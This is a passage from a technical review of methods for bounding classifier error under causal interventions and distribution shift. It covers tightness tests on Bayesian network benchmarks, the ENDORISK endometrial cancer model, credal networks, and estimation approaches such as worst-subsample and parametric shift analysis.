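| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Car model | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| Driving history and car model | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Driving history and cushioning | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Car model and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Changing a driver's recorded history doesn't affect medical costs, so high-cost cases stay at 7.2%. But the classifier predicts a low cost for anyone whose history is "None", whatever their age and car. If every driver has that record, the classifier misses all the high-cost cases instead of about a third of them, and its error rate is 7.2%. This intervention belongs to the set, so the bound of 7.2% is exact.

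Changing the cushioning does not change any predictions, because cushioning is not an input to the classifier and does not affect one. Worse cushioning makes high medical costs more common, and some of the additional high-cost cases involve drivers the classifier had predicted would have low costs. Changing the car model can reduce accuracy by changing both the predictions and the costs, since car model is an input and also affects costs.

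The two kinds of harm reinforce each other. Driving history alone adds 4.7 percentage points to the false negatives and cushioning alone adds 3.6, so the total would be 10.8% if the effects simply added up. The bound for both together is 12.9%, because once the classifier misses every expensive case, each additional expensive case becomes a false negative.

They also need different remedies. The insurer could stop its classifier from treating a clean record as decisive. But no rule using the same three inputs could detect a change in cushioning, so the insurer would have to start recording cushioning or accept the risk.

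The case study gives only upper bounds, so it does not show how close most of these figures are to the true worst case. For car model and cushioning, a search in a separate test of what appears to be the same intervention set found an intervention that produces 11.8% false negatives, so the true worst case lies between 11.8% and 13.0%.

### How close the bounds are to each other

For the tightness tests, Wang and colleagues chose 17 intervention sets, two to four per network, with one to nine changeable variables in each set. They bounded false negatives and false positives for each set, giving 34 pairs of bounds. Each run took a few seconds at most.

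In 13 of the 34 pairs, the lower and upper bounds agree to every printed digit. In 32 they differ by less than 0.02. The table shows a selection, including the worst results.

| Network | Changeable variables | Error | Before | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | 1 (report of grunting) | False positive | 0.1629 | 0.1947 | 0.1947 |
| child | 3 (X-ray, sickness, grunting) | False positive | 0.1629 | 0.2762 | 0.3069 |
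| child | 3 (oxygen and carbon dioxide findings) | False positive | 0.1629 | 0.1717 | 0.2009 |
| insurance | 2 (car model, cushioning) | False negative | 0.0245 | 0.1181 | 0.1276 |
| insurance | 6 | False negative | 0.0245 | 0.3275 | 0.3433 |
| insurance | 6 | False positive | 0.1981 | 0.9123 | 0.9130 |
| win95pts | 9 | False negative | 0.2106 | 0.2163 | 0.2191 |
| win95pts | 7 | False negative | 0.2106 | 0.2109 | 0.2117 |
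| win95pts | 1 (whether the problem repeats) | False negative | 0.2106 | 0.2972 | 0.2985 |
| hepar2 | 7 | False negative | 0.0367 | 0.1029 | 0.1029 |
| andes | 4 | False negative | 0.00140 | 0.00140 | 0.00254 |

Both gaps above 0.02 are for false positives in the child network. A hospital that could tolerate false positives in at most 29% of cases could not tell from these bounds whether the classifier would stay within that limit when the mechanisms for X-rays, sickness and grunting change.

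For andes the gap is only about 0.001, but the upper bound is 1.8 times the lower bound. The search found nothing worse than the original environment, so it is unclear whether the interventions do any harm. The partial ordering of the andes circuit may have loosened the upper bound.

A small gap between the bounds is weaker evidence for the method when the interventions barely affect the classifier's errors. With seven changeable variables in win95pts, the bounds on false negatives are 0.0008 apart, but the rise itself could be anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.0011. The strongest evidence comes from sets of changeable variables that can greatly increase errors and still have close bounds. In hepar2, false negatives nearly triple and the bounds coincide. In the insurance network with six changeable variables, false negatives rise from 2.5% to at least 32.7%, and the bounds are 1.6 percentage points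 apart.

Which mechanisms change seems to matter more than how many. In win95pts, changing one of the classifier's inputs (whether the printing problem repeats) raises false negatives from 21% to about 30%, while changing nine other variables together raises them to 22% at most. The bounds can also prove that changes are harmless. For the insurer's classifier, both bounds equal the original error probabilities when only the damage to the driver's own car, the anti-theft device and the cost of damage to the other car may change.

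Allowing new arrows made little difference. One structural set for the insurance network lets the choice of car depend on 12 facts, including the driver's age, skill and mileage. The upper bound on false negatives rose only from 0.1276 to 0.1297, and the search found no worse case than it had without the arrows.

These tests favour the method in some respects. The classifiers are small, and Wang and colleagues derived each one from the network they used to test it. A company's classifier, learned from a limited number of records, would fit its environment less well. The bounds would still be valid for it, but nobody can infer from these tests how tight they would be. In three of the five networks, the label has no causes and none of the intervention sets includes it. Interventions in those three networks can mislead the classifier but cannot change how common the condition it predicts is,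 so only the insurance and hepar2 tests cover both kinds of harm from the case study.

### Environments in which the classifier fails

The six changeable variables in the largest insurance set are socio-economic status, risk aversion, theft, mileage, car model and cushioning. When they change, false positives can rise from 19.8% of cases to over 91.2%. The second figure is a lower bound, so some permitted intervention produces it, and the classifier's accuracy is then below 9%.

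Before any intervention, the classifier's accuracy is 77.7%, lower than the 92.8% the insurer would get by predicting a low cost for everyone. The classifier catches about two thirds of the expensive cases but raises many false alarms in doing so. An insurer that looked only at the bounds on false negatives would miss how much worse the false alarms can become.

The guaranteed accuracies, found by subtracting both upper bounds from 1, vary widely:

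| Network | Changeable variables | Original accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts | 2 (state of the network connection and network printing) | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| child | 3 (X-ray, sickness, grunting) | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| insurance | 2 (car model, cushioning) | 77.7% | 45.6% |
| insurance | 6 | 77.7% | None |

For the six insurance variables, the two upper bounds add up to more than 1, so they guarantee nothing about accuracy. But they allow for the worst case, and there is little reason to expect a population's wealth, mileage and cars to all shift in the way that causes one insurer's classifier to make the most errors.

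One result for hepar2, in which false positives reach 0.9041, needs to be set aside. The appendix lists alcoholism as the only changeable variable in that set and in another where false positives reach only 0.2408. The lower and upper bounds match in both cases, so the same problem has two different exact answers, which is impossible. The higher figure also conflicts with a third set, which contains alcoholism and six other variables but has an upper bound of 0.438, because adding variables can never lower the worst case.

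The mistake is probably in the list rather than the number. In the set with the higher figure, the maximum false negative and false positive probabilities add up to almost exactly 1, as we would expect if the changed variable could force the prediction either way without changing the label. One of the classifier's inputs might do that. Whichever is wrong, 0.9041 is not evidence about what a change in alcoholism can do.

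### One pass instead of ten million

For the insurance set with six changeable variables, Wang and colleagues estimate that Chan and Darwiche's sensitivity analysis would need about 10 million passes through a circuit to find the worst case. The upper-bound algorithm needs only one pass through a larger circuit, which is still roughly a million times less computation.

This comparison counts operations and does not measure running time. The extra operations would give the true worst case instead of an upper bound, but the bound on false negatives is at most 0.0158 too high here, which would not matter to an insurer with a threshold of, say, 0.1 or 0.4. The single pass also covers structural interventions, for which the earlier method gives no guarantee.

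### A model of cancer patients

The five networks are benchmarks, and no company or hospital needed the results. In *Bayesian Network Models of Causal Interventions in Healthcare Decision Making*, Velikzhanin, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022) looked for medical models on which the software could answer practical questions. They searched PubMed, ScienceDirect and Scopus for work on Bayesian networks and clinical decisions. They used the search term "causal" instead of "intervention" because "intervention" can mean any treatment in medicine.

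By August 2022 the researchers had collected 1,042 abstracts. In more than 90% of cases the data or the model was unavailable, so an outsider could not compute a bound for most published medical networks. Their review included only 34 articles. They judged three models particularly suitable: one for endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the uterus), one for the spread of breast cancer, and one for preventing falls in elderly patients. They at first called the falls model the best suited, but their reported experiments use only the endometrial cancer model.

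The cancer model, ENDORISK, estimates the risk that endometrial cancer has spread to the lymph nodes (lymph node metastasis), which helps doctors decide how extensively to operate. Reijnen, Gogou and colleagues built it from expert knowledge and the records of 763 patients at ten European hospitals (*Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model*, 2020).

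Velikzhanin and colleagues built a classifier that labels a patient as at risk if the estimated probability of metastasis is above 5%. Its six inputs are the tumour's grade before surgery and five laboratory markers. They then allowed changes in the mechanism for adjuvant therapy, which is treatment given in addition to surgery, such as radiotherapy or chemotherapy. Another experiment, on survival, used a different classifier and also allowed changes in the recurrence of the cancer.

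| Outcome | Mechanisms that may change | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph node metastasis | Therapy | 0.591 |
| False negative for metastasis | Therapy | 0.00109 |
| Regional or distant recurrence | Therapy | 0.377 |
| Survival for five years | Therapy and recurrence | 1.0 |

They conclude that under the worst treatment policy about 60% of patients could develop metastasis, compared with 9% now, and that the classifier would still miss hardly any of these cases. But they report no lower bounds, so they have not shown that any policy would produce a rate that high, even within the model.

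The survival result is weaker still. The software looks for the best case, and the paper takes the resulting bound of 1 as a sign that there may be much room for improvement. But a bound of 1 would hold for any disease and any treatment. The intervention set also lets the analyst stipulate that no cancer recurs, which no doctor can ensure.

### Does therapy cause metastasis in this model?

The 59% figure also depends on reading ENDORISK's arrow from therapy to metastasis as causal. Reijnen and colleagues say the arrows can often be read causally, but they validated the network only as a predictor. Among 446 Norwegian patients, the network assigned a higher risk to a patient with metastasis than to one without 82% of the time. Predictive success doesn't establish what would happen if doctors changed the treatment.

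An obvious alternative explanation for the link is that doctors give chemotherapy mostly to patients in whom surgeons have found metastases. Reijnen and colleagues note that finding metastasis during the initial treatment helps doctors choose suitable adjuvant therapy. If they do choose chemotherapy this way, metastasis will be common among chemotherapy patients in the records, and a network with an arrow from therapy to metastasis will wrongly predict that giving chemotherapy to everyone spreads the cancer. A bound computed from that network would contain the same error.

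Later work on the same 763 patients gives further reason for caution. In *Risk Assessment of Lymph Node Metastases in Endometrial Cancer Patients*, Zanga, Bernasconi and colleagues (2023) added the treating hospital to the network and obtained an arrow from the hospital to p53, a tumour marker. A hospital does not cause a patient's tumour marker, so they attribute such arrows to bias in the data. They also list assumptions that researchers would have to verify before estimating the effect of therapy on metastasis, including that no unmeasured common cause distorts the estimate.

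Missing data are a large part of the problem. Lymph node status was unknown for 35% of the patients, and the level of the marker CA-125 was unknown for 47%. *The Impact of Missing Data on Causal Discovery* (Zanga, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2023) compares two graphs learned from these records. The first was learned under the assumption that whether a value is missing depends only on recorded facts. The second, which fits the data better, was learned under the assumption that it can also depend on the missing value itself.

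Both graphs have an arrow from chemotherapy to metastasis, which somewhat supports the causal reading, although an algorithm that learns from observational data can get the direction of an arrow wrong. Only the graph with the stricter assumption links radiotherapy to metastasis. Zanga and colleagues consider that link spurious, since radiotherapy treats the tissue around the uterus and doctors do not expect it to affect the lymph nodes.

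The graphs also differ on the tumour markers, which matters for the most reassuring result, the bound of 0.00109 on false negatives. Velikzhanin and colleagues suggest that the classifier is robust because markers such as p53 are effects of metastasis and so change with it. The better-fitting graph does show p53 and CA-125 as effects of metastasis, but in the other graph metastasis has no effects. If that graph were right, a change in therapy could cause more metastases without altering the markers, and the classifier would still label those patients safe.

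Data from real patients make the bound look optimistic even without an intervention. When Reijnen and colleagues tested ENDORISK on the Norwegian patients with the same 5% cut-off, 4 of the 446 had metastases despite a low predicted risk. That rate, 0.9%, is about eight times the supposed maximum. The comparison is rough, because ENDORISK uses more inputs than the six-input classifier and 88% of the Norwegian patients had no recorded CA-125 level. But the bound allows only the therapy mechanism to change and assumes that every other probability in the network is exactly right, which is unlikely for patients in another country.

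Neither Wang and colleagues nor Velikzhanin and colleagues compared a bound with what happened after a real intervention. A hospital that had changed its treatment policy could make this comparison from its records. If errors rose above the upper bound, either the causal model was wrong or a mechanism the analyst had assumed was fixed had changed. If errors stayed below it, the hospital would learn less, because its policy change was probably far from the worst one the bound covers.

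## Guarantees when the causal model is imprecise

The basic problem requires each mechanism to be either known exactly or completely free, and few real mechanisms are. For example, an insurer estimates accident risks from a limited number of records, so its figures are approximate. Credal sets let the analyst give a range for each probability, and Wijk and colleagues compute bounds that are guaranteed to hold for all probabilities within those ranges.

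### Credal sets and credal networks

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the analyst assumes contains the true one. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025) also requires the set to include its boundary and every mixture of its members. For a variable with two values, such a set is an interval, for example "between 20% and 60% of risk-seeking drivers take the class".

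A credal Bayesian network is a graph with a credal set for each row of each probability table. It represents every ordinary network obtained by picking one distribution from each set. The picks are independent, so the model cannot express a link between rows, such as a discount that raises enrolment by the same amount among both kinds of driver. Leaving out such a link only adds possible networks, so an upper bound stays valid but may be higher than necessary.

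The maximum marginal probability problem is to find the highest probability that a bad event e has in any of these networks:

MAR_max(N, C, e) = the maximum of p(e) over all choices of tables from C,

where N is the augmented network and C is the collection of credal sets. IntRob is the special case in which the set for a changeable row contains every distribution and the set for any other row contains exactly one.

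Realistic limits can reverse a verdict. The insurer's rule failed its threshold of 0.1 because the worst case was 0.126 when car choice and the driving class could both change freely. Suppose the insurer is sure that at most 60% of risk-seeking drivers will take the class, and leaves everything else about the two mechanisms free. The worst case is then

0.105 × 0.6 + 0.021 × 1 = 0.084,

and the rule passes. It would go on passing with any limit up to about 75%, so the insurer only has to be confident that a quarter of risk-seeking drivers will stay away.

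### Choosing the ranges

Rocchi and colleagues describe two ways to build a range. The imprecise Dirichlet model adds S imaginary cases to the N real ones and lets the imaginary cases have any outcome. If n of the N drivers covered by a row had an accident, the range for the accident probability runs from

n / (N + S) to (n + S) / (N + S).

With S = 2, 4 accidents among 10 drivers give a range of 0.33 to 0.50, and 40 among 100 give 0.39 to 0.41. Rows with fewer cases get wider ranges. A standard 95% confidence interval for 40 out of 100 is much wider than the Dirichlet range, running from about 0.3 to 0.5. The Dirichlet range reflects doubt about the starting assumptions but does not account for random variation in the sample, so the true risk could easily lie outside it.

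The other method, ε-contamination, assumes that a fraction ε of cases follow an unknown distribution and the rest follow the original row. With ε = 0.1, a probability of 0.2 becomes a range of 0.18 to 0.28. The two kinds of mechanism in the basic problem are the extreme cases, with the row known exactly at ε = 0 and completely free at ε = 1.

For probabilities estimated from data, Wijk and colleagues suggest confidence intervals. The guarantee is then only as trustworthy as all the intervals together. If each of 100 independent intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all of them do is only about 0.6%. The analyst would need intervals of 99.95% each to be 95% confident in the whole set. (A few misses need not make the bound wrong, but the guarantee no longer excludes it.)

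### How the method bounds the worst case

The probability of the bad event is linear in each row's entries, so at least one worst case uses a corner of each credal set. A corner is a distribution that is not a mixture of others in the set. If a row is completely free, its corners are the rows of zeros and ones from the basic problem. An exact search has to compare combinations of corners, and *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) reports about 69 billion potential combinations for one small network.

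Wijk and colleagues avoid this search. They compile the same kind of circuit as before, with causes before effects, then move the table entries from the leaves to the additions. Each row becomes the weights on the branches of the additions where it applies. In the two-coin circuit, for example, 0.9 and 0.1 become the weights on the branches for the two sides of Y.

A single pass from the leaves to the top then gives the upper bound. As before, copies of the same row at different additions may take different values, so the bound can be too high but never too low. The new step is to choose the weights at each addition that make the sum as large as the ranges allow. For example, if an addition has four branches with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and each weight may lie between 0.2 and 0.3, every branch first gets the minimum weight of 0.2. The remaining 0.2 is split between the two branches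 with the largest values, raising their weights to the limit of 0.3 and giving a sum of 0.63. Choosing the weights this way is quick, so the whole pass stays fast.

### Three strains of a disease

Wijk and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional disease that has three strains. Only the third is severe enough to need an expensive treatment. Doctors cannot observe the strain, but they see whether a patient has symptoms and whether a test is positive.

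| | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Strain 3 (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive test | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability of symptoms | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The mix of strains may vary from place to place, but the severe strain never accounts for more than 10% of patients. The bad event is that a patient with the severe strain goes untreated. The rule is to treat patients who have both symptoms and a positive test, or neither. At the middle of the ranges, this means treating only 23% of patients with either mild strain.

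In this example the circuit branches on the strain, then the test, then the symptoms. The row for symptoms under the severe strain therefore has two copies, one for each test result. After a positive test, patients go untreated if they have no symptoms, so the algorithm sets the probability of symptoms as low as possible, at 0.4. After a negative test, patients go untreated if they do have symptoms, so the algorithm sets it as high as possible, at 0.8. The bound is

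0.1 × [0.5 × (1 − 0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8] = 0.07.

A real network has only one probability of symptoms for the severe strain, v, and it must serve both test results. The probability of the bad event is then

0.1 × [0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v] = 0.05,

whatever v is. The exact worst case is 0.05, and the algorithm finds it if the circuit branches on symptoms before the test. The uncertain row then has only one copy. The test row has two, but its probability is known exactly, so they cannot disagree.

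With a threshold of 0.06, only the second circuit would prove the rule safe. The theorem on the tightness of the upper bound shows that 0.07 is the exact worst case if symptoms may also depend on the test result. A hospital should use 0.07 if it suspects such a link among patients with the severe strain, perhaps because symptoms and the test result both depend on how long ago the patient caught the disease.

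In the basic problem, an analyst who lets the mix of strains change must allow for a place where every patient has the severe strain, and the worst case there is 0.5. Adding a range that caps the severe strain at 10% of patients makes the guarantee ten times stronger.

### Results on benchmark networks

Wijk and colleagues tested the method on 960 queries over 377 networks from *CREPO* (Cabañas and Antonucci, 2021), a public repository of randomly generated credal networks with at most ten variables. An exact method answered 768 of the queries and ran out of memory (16 GB) on the other 192. The table covers the 768 answered queries, and its times include circuit compilation.

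| Method | Result | Average difference from the exact answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact elimination | Exact | 0 | 626 ms |
| ApproxLP | Lower bound | −0.0523 | 384 ms |
| Wijk and colleagues' search | Lower bound | −0.0432 | 52 ms |
| Wijk and colleagues, one order | Upper bound | +0.0018 | 8 ms |
| Wijk and colleagues, best of 30 orders | Upper bound | +0.0015 | 827 ms |

The upper bound from a single order is 0.0018 too high on average, and computing it takes about an eightieth of the time of the exact method. Trying 30 orders barely improves the bound and takes longer than computing the exact answer. On the 192 harder queries, the extra orders lower the bound more, by 0.022 on average, but its error there is unknown because there are no exact answers to compare it with.

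ApproxLP, an established approximate method, searches for a harmful choice of tables, so its result can underestimate the worst case and gives no guarantee about it. Its poor accuracy in the table calls for some caution, because Cabañas and Antonucci report a root-mean-square error of 0.0058 for ApproxLP on their repository. The average absolute error cannot exceed the root-mean-square error, so the two tests must have used different queries or settings. This difference affects the comparison of lower bounds but not the accuracy of the upper bound.

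The largest test used hepar2, the liver disease network with 70 variables, and let every probability in it vary by 0.1. The exact method and ApproxLP both ran out of memory even without a classifier. With a classifier, computing the upper bound took 291 seconds, almost all of it for compilation. Over 100 random queries, the lower bound was on average 0.092 below the upper bound. On the smaller networks, most of the gap came from error in the lower bound. The same may be true here, but a hospital that needed a precise answer could not rely on that.

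Other fast methods with guarantees have had less success. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, assign probability to sets of values instead of single values. They tested this on chains of variables, for which exact answers are easy to compute, and concluded that the resulting intervals are often too wide to be useful. Some ways of assigning probability to sets also give invalid bounds. With the four branch values and weight limits used above, the lowest possible sum is 0.52, but one plausible assignment gives a "lower bound" of 0.54.

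### Credal sets without a causal model

Recent work on classifiers uses credal sets without a causal model. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) measure how far a classifier's learned probabilities can move before a given prediction changes. For generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests, they use a bottom-up pass much like Wijk and colleagues' algorithm. Their pass is exact because each set of weights belongs to a single node, so there are no copies that could take different values.

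Detavernier and De Bock found that more robust predictions were more often right on 11 datasets. When they discarded the least robust 10% of naive Bayes predictions, the average accuracy on the rest was 82%, and when they discarded 90%, it was 93%. Standard measures of uncertainty performed about as well, although some require retraining the classifier many times. A robust prediction can still be wrong, so the robustness score helps to decide which cases to pass to a human but does not guarantee a maximum error rate.

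*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) builds credal sets for neural networks. The set for a new case is large if the training data contain few similar cases, and the final prediction is the one that does best under the worst distribution in the set. This protects against unfamiliar inputs but not against a familiar input whose meaning has changed. For example, after the insurer's discount, more of the drivers over 25 with a luxury car and a driving class are risk-seeking, but their inputs look the same as before, so the credal set would stay just as narrow.

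In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) come closer to a causal model by listing plausible input distributions separately from plausible labelling mechanisms. For example, input distributions from three hospitals and labelling mechanisms from two annotators give six combinations, and the credal set contains all their mixtures. A classifier's highest error occurs at one of the six, so the analyst can check each one. They also find that a modest shift in the inputs can greatly increase the classifier's error if it moves cases into a region where the annotators disagree.

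### If the causal graph is wrong

Ranges for the probabilities do not protect against an error in the graph. A bound computed from the wrong graph is correct for the analyst's model, but the classifier may actually do worse than the bound. In the two-coin example, an analyst who draws X → Y can prove that no change to X lowers the accuracy below 0.9, but if Y actually causes X, the accuracy can fall to 0.

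If the causal graph contains an unnecessary arrow, the analysis still covers the real interventions, so the bound remains valid, though it may be too high. A missing arrow, a reversed arrow or a missing common cause can make the bound too low. It is therefore safer to include an arrow when its existence is in doubt. If its direction is in doubt, including both directions would create a loop, so the analyst has to study two graphs, one for each direction.

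A hidden common cause is easier to handle if the analyst knows how it acts, even without knowing how probable its values are. Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020) show in *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* that the observed data then put linear constraints on those probabilities, which turns the causal model into a credal network. If the data do not determine the effect of an intervention, the network gives exact bounds on it.

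### Several graphs that fit the same data

When the data are consistent with several causal graphs, the analyst can fit the probability tables for each graph and compute a lower and an upper bound on IntRob. If the true graph is among these candidates, the true worst case is between the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound, since the range has to cover every candidate. For the two coins and changes to X, the highest probability of error is 0.1 in one graph and 1 in the other, so the analyst can conclude only that the true worst case is between 0.1 and 1.

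The number of candidate graphs can also be a problem. For a chain of 20 variables, 20 graphs fit the same data, but for ten variables that are all directly linked, about 3.6 million graphs do.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case approach to a related problem, advising people on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. In its example, the data do not show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The advice that takes the least effort under each causal graph fails if the other graph is correct, while changing both savings and debt works in either case with slightly more effort.

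They then simulated 1,000 applicants whose features formed a chain of 20 variables. When the advice had to work under all 20 graphs, 341 applicants received it, and it succeeded for 251 of them in the model that generated the data. When it had to work under only 80% of the graphs, 436 applicants received it but it succeeded for only 184, because the true graph could be among the four under which the advice was allowed to fail. The advice for all 436 had passed a fresh check against the fitted models.

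Even the strict requirement failed for 90 of the 341 applicants, although the true graph was always among the candidates. Li and colleagues fitted the mechanisms to just 128 cases, and their allowance for error in the fitted mechanisms had no calibrated guarantee. A guarantee for a classifier would likewise need both a list of graphs that includes the true one and reliable ranges for the probabilities within each graph.

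Training can also target the worst case over possible graphs. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to train a classifier to reduce the largest unfairness found across the statistical adjustments that a partly known causal graph allows.

Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, weights each graph by its probability instead of using only the worst case. For example, an agency deciding whether to expand a job training programme may not know whether training leads to employment or good job prospects lead people to seek training. If the first graph has a probability of 60%, it gets a weight of 0.6 in the decision. This makes sense for choosing the policy with the best expected result, and it matters most when the graphs are about equally likely and imply very different effects. But it does not give a guarantee. Averaging the two coin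 graphs equally would give a worst-case error of 0.55, which is wrong for both.

### Experiments that rule out candidates

An experiment might shorten the list of graphs, even though more data of the same kind would not. For example, an insurer could try its discount in one region before offering it everywhere. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure: carry out an intervention for which the remaining candidate models predict different results, discard the models that were wrong, and repeat until no permitted intervention up to a chosen cost would separate the models that remain. If the true model was on the original list, every remaining model then correctly predicts the results of all permitted interventions up to that cost, including untried ones.

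No method that relies on passive data can match this. Khanzadeh and colleagues consider the two candidate models that disagree on the largest share of interventions. They prove that, for at least one model that fits the data, a passive method's expected share of wrong predictions is at least half the share on which these two disagree, however much data the method has. This is because any prediction is wrong under at least one of the two wherever they disagree.

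Their experiments use pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the first digit determines which of the other two decides the label. In the training pictures, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' outputs differed from the label based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time, because the classifiers had learned to rely on colour.

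Khanzadeh and colleagues then used their procedure to identify what 18 other networks relied on, which took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the list included the true model.

None of the candidate models correctly described how three of the networks worked. All the candidates implied that changing a certain internal signal would affect the output, but it had no effect. The procedure tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, so it never checked this shared mistake. When the permitted interventions included changes to that signal and the cost limit was high, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate and no warning. Testing twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the false certificates.

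## Estimating the worst case without a full causal model

Wang and colleagues' circuit bounds, and the credal networks that extend them, require a causal graph of the whole environment and a probability or range for every mechanism that is not completely free. A hospital that buys a classifier rarely has all this. It may have only records of past patients and a suspicion about which mechanism will change, or data from a few other hospitals. Several methods can assess a fixed classifier from such partial knowledge, but only some give a guarantee, and the others give estimates that can understate how bad the worst case is.

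### The worst part of one dataset

In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) search for the worst case within a single dataset. The analyst chooses variables W whose distribution may change and variables Z whose distribution stays fixed. The way all other variables depend on W and Z must also stay fixed. For example, an analyst studying a change in how doctors order laboratory tests could let W be whether a doctor ordered the test and Z be the patient's age and disease.

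The analyst also chooses a proportion, 1 − α. The method looks for the part of the data, of that size, on which the classifier does worst, while keeping the distribution of Z the same as in the full data:

worst-case risk = the maximum of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α.

Here μ(W, Z) is the classifier's average loss on cases with given values of W and Z, and h(W, Z) is the share of those cases that go into the subsample. The loss measures how bad a prediction is. If it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the risk is the probability of error.

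In the insurance example, suppose the insurer has recorded each driver's attitude to risk, holds it fixed, and lets the driving class vary. Only 20% of risk-seeking drivers take the class. If the subsample contains half of the drivers of each kind, that share can rise to 40%, and if it contains a third, to 60%. The share of cautious drivers can reach 100% in both cases. The probability of the bad event, an accident in the low-premium group, is 0.019 in the full data. It rises to

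0.078 × 0.4 + 0.00455 × 1 = 0.036

for a half and to 0.051 for a third. With a fifth, the subsample can consist entirely of drivers who took the class, and the probability is 0.083.

The insurer needs the right records for this, but not a complete graph or any probability tables. Without data on attitude to risk, it would estimate that the probability of the bad event if everyone took the class is 0.031 instead of 0.083, because most drivers who take the class now are cautious. For the result to describe an intervention, Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore require Z to account for the common causes of W and the variables W affects. They also warn that records from an emergency department cannot show how a classifier would perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients.

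The result is a statistical estimate because the analyst learns μ from a finite number of cases. The method corrects for some of the bias that machine learning introduces at this step and gives a confidence interval that is valid for large samples under certain conditions. A smaller subsample makes the interval wider. The learned μ may also smooth over rare kinds of case with a high loss, which would make the worst-case estimate too low.

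Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They used records of 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital, where doctors ordered a certain test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered it for 23%. When the worst subsample contained 39% of the data, its testing rate was also 23%, and the classifier's estimated accuracy on it was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

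This is only one pair of hospitals, and accuracy is a poor measure for a rare disease. In the full dataset, 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a classifier that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate.

### Small changes to a mechanism

It is hard to know what proportion of the data the subsample should contain. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the subsample contains less than 27% of the data, the worst one consists entirely of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, which implies a testing policy that no hospital would adopt.

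The analyst can instead limit how much the mechanism itself changes. For a variable with two values, the analyst adds a shift δ to the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Raising the share of risk-seeking drivers who take the class from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds by six, so δ is ln 6, or about 1.79. The analyst can use one shift for everybody or a separate one for each kind of case, and can change several mechanisms at once.

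The next step is to approximate the average loss after the shift by a quadratic formula:

E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + δ·g + ½ δ·Hδ, maximised over all shifts δ no longer than λ.

The vector g contains the slope of the average loss for each shift, and the matrix H contains the curvatures, including the interactions between shifts. For a single shift that applies to everybody, the slope is the average covariance between the loss and W among cases with the same Z. The analyst can estimate g and H from the original data. A fast algorithm then finds the maximum of the formula, though finding the exact maximum is hard in general.

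If only the risk-seeking drivers' mechanism shifts, the formula for the insurance example is

0.0192 + 0.0125δ + 0.0037δ².

For δ = 1.79 this gives 0.054, slightly above the true 0.050. The formula can also give a value that is too low. If cautious drivers' log-odds of taking the class rise by 2, the share who take it rises from 80% to 96.7%, but a quadratic approximation gives 92.8%. The maximum of the formula is therefore not a bound. Thams and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation error for a shift in one variable, but it depends on how the loss behaves in the shifted environments, where the analyst has no data.

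To check the method against known answers, they generated artificial pictures of faces from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, and trained a classifier to predict gender from the picture. They then searched for the most harmful shift in the attributes, using 31 adjustable parameters and λ = 2. Over 100 repetitions, the shifts the formula selected lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, compared with the formula's estimate of 86.3%.

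The usual alternative to the quadratic formula is to reweight the original cases to resemble the new environment. A search based on reweighting took about 200 times as long and found less harmful shifts. It also predicted their effect badly, estimating an average accuracy of 82.1% when the actual figure was 88.9%. With λ = 8, the shifts selected by the quadratic formula lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average.

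Thams and colleagues needed a model of how the attributes depend on each other, but not of how they produce the pixels. Their estimate therefore covers only changes in recorded attributes, and would not cover a new camera that made the same faces look different.

### Data from several environments

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to bound a classifier's risk in a new environment using data from other environments. An insurer entering a new region, for example, could use data from other regions. The analyst draws a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks, for each existing dataset, the mechanisms that may differ from those in the new environment. The diagram can include hidden common causes, and it needs no probability tables because the data provide the numbers.

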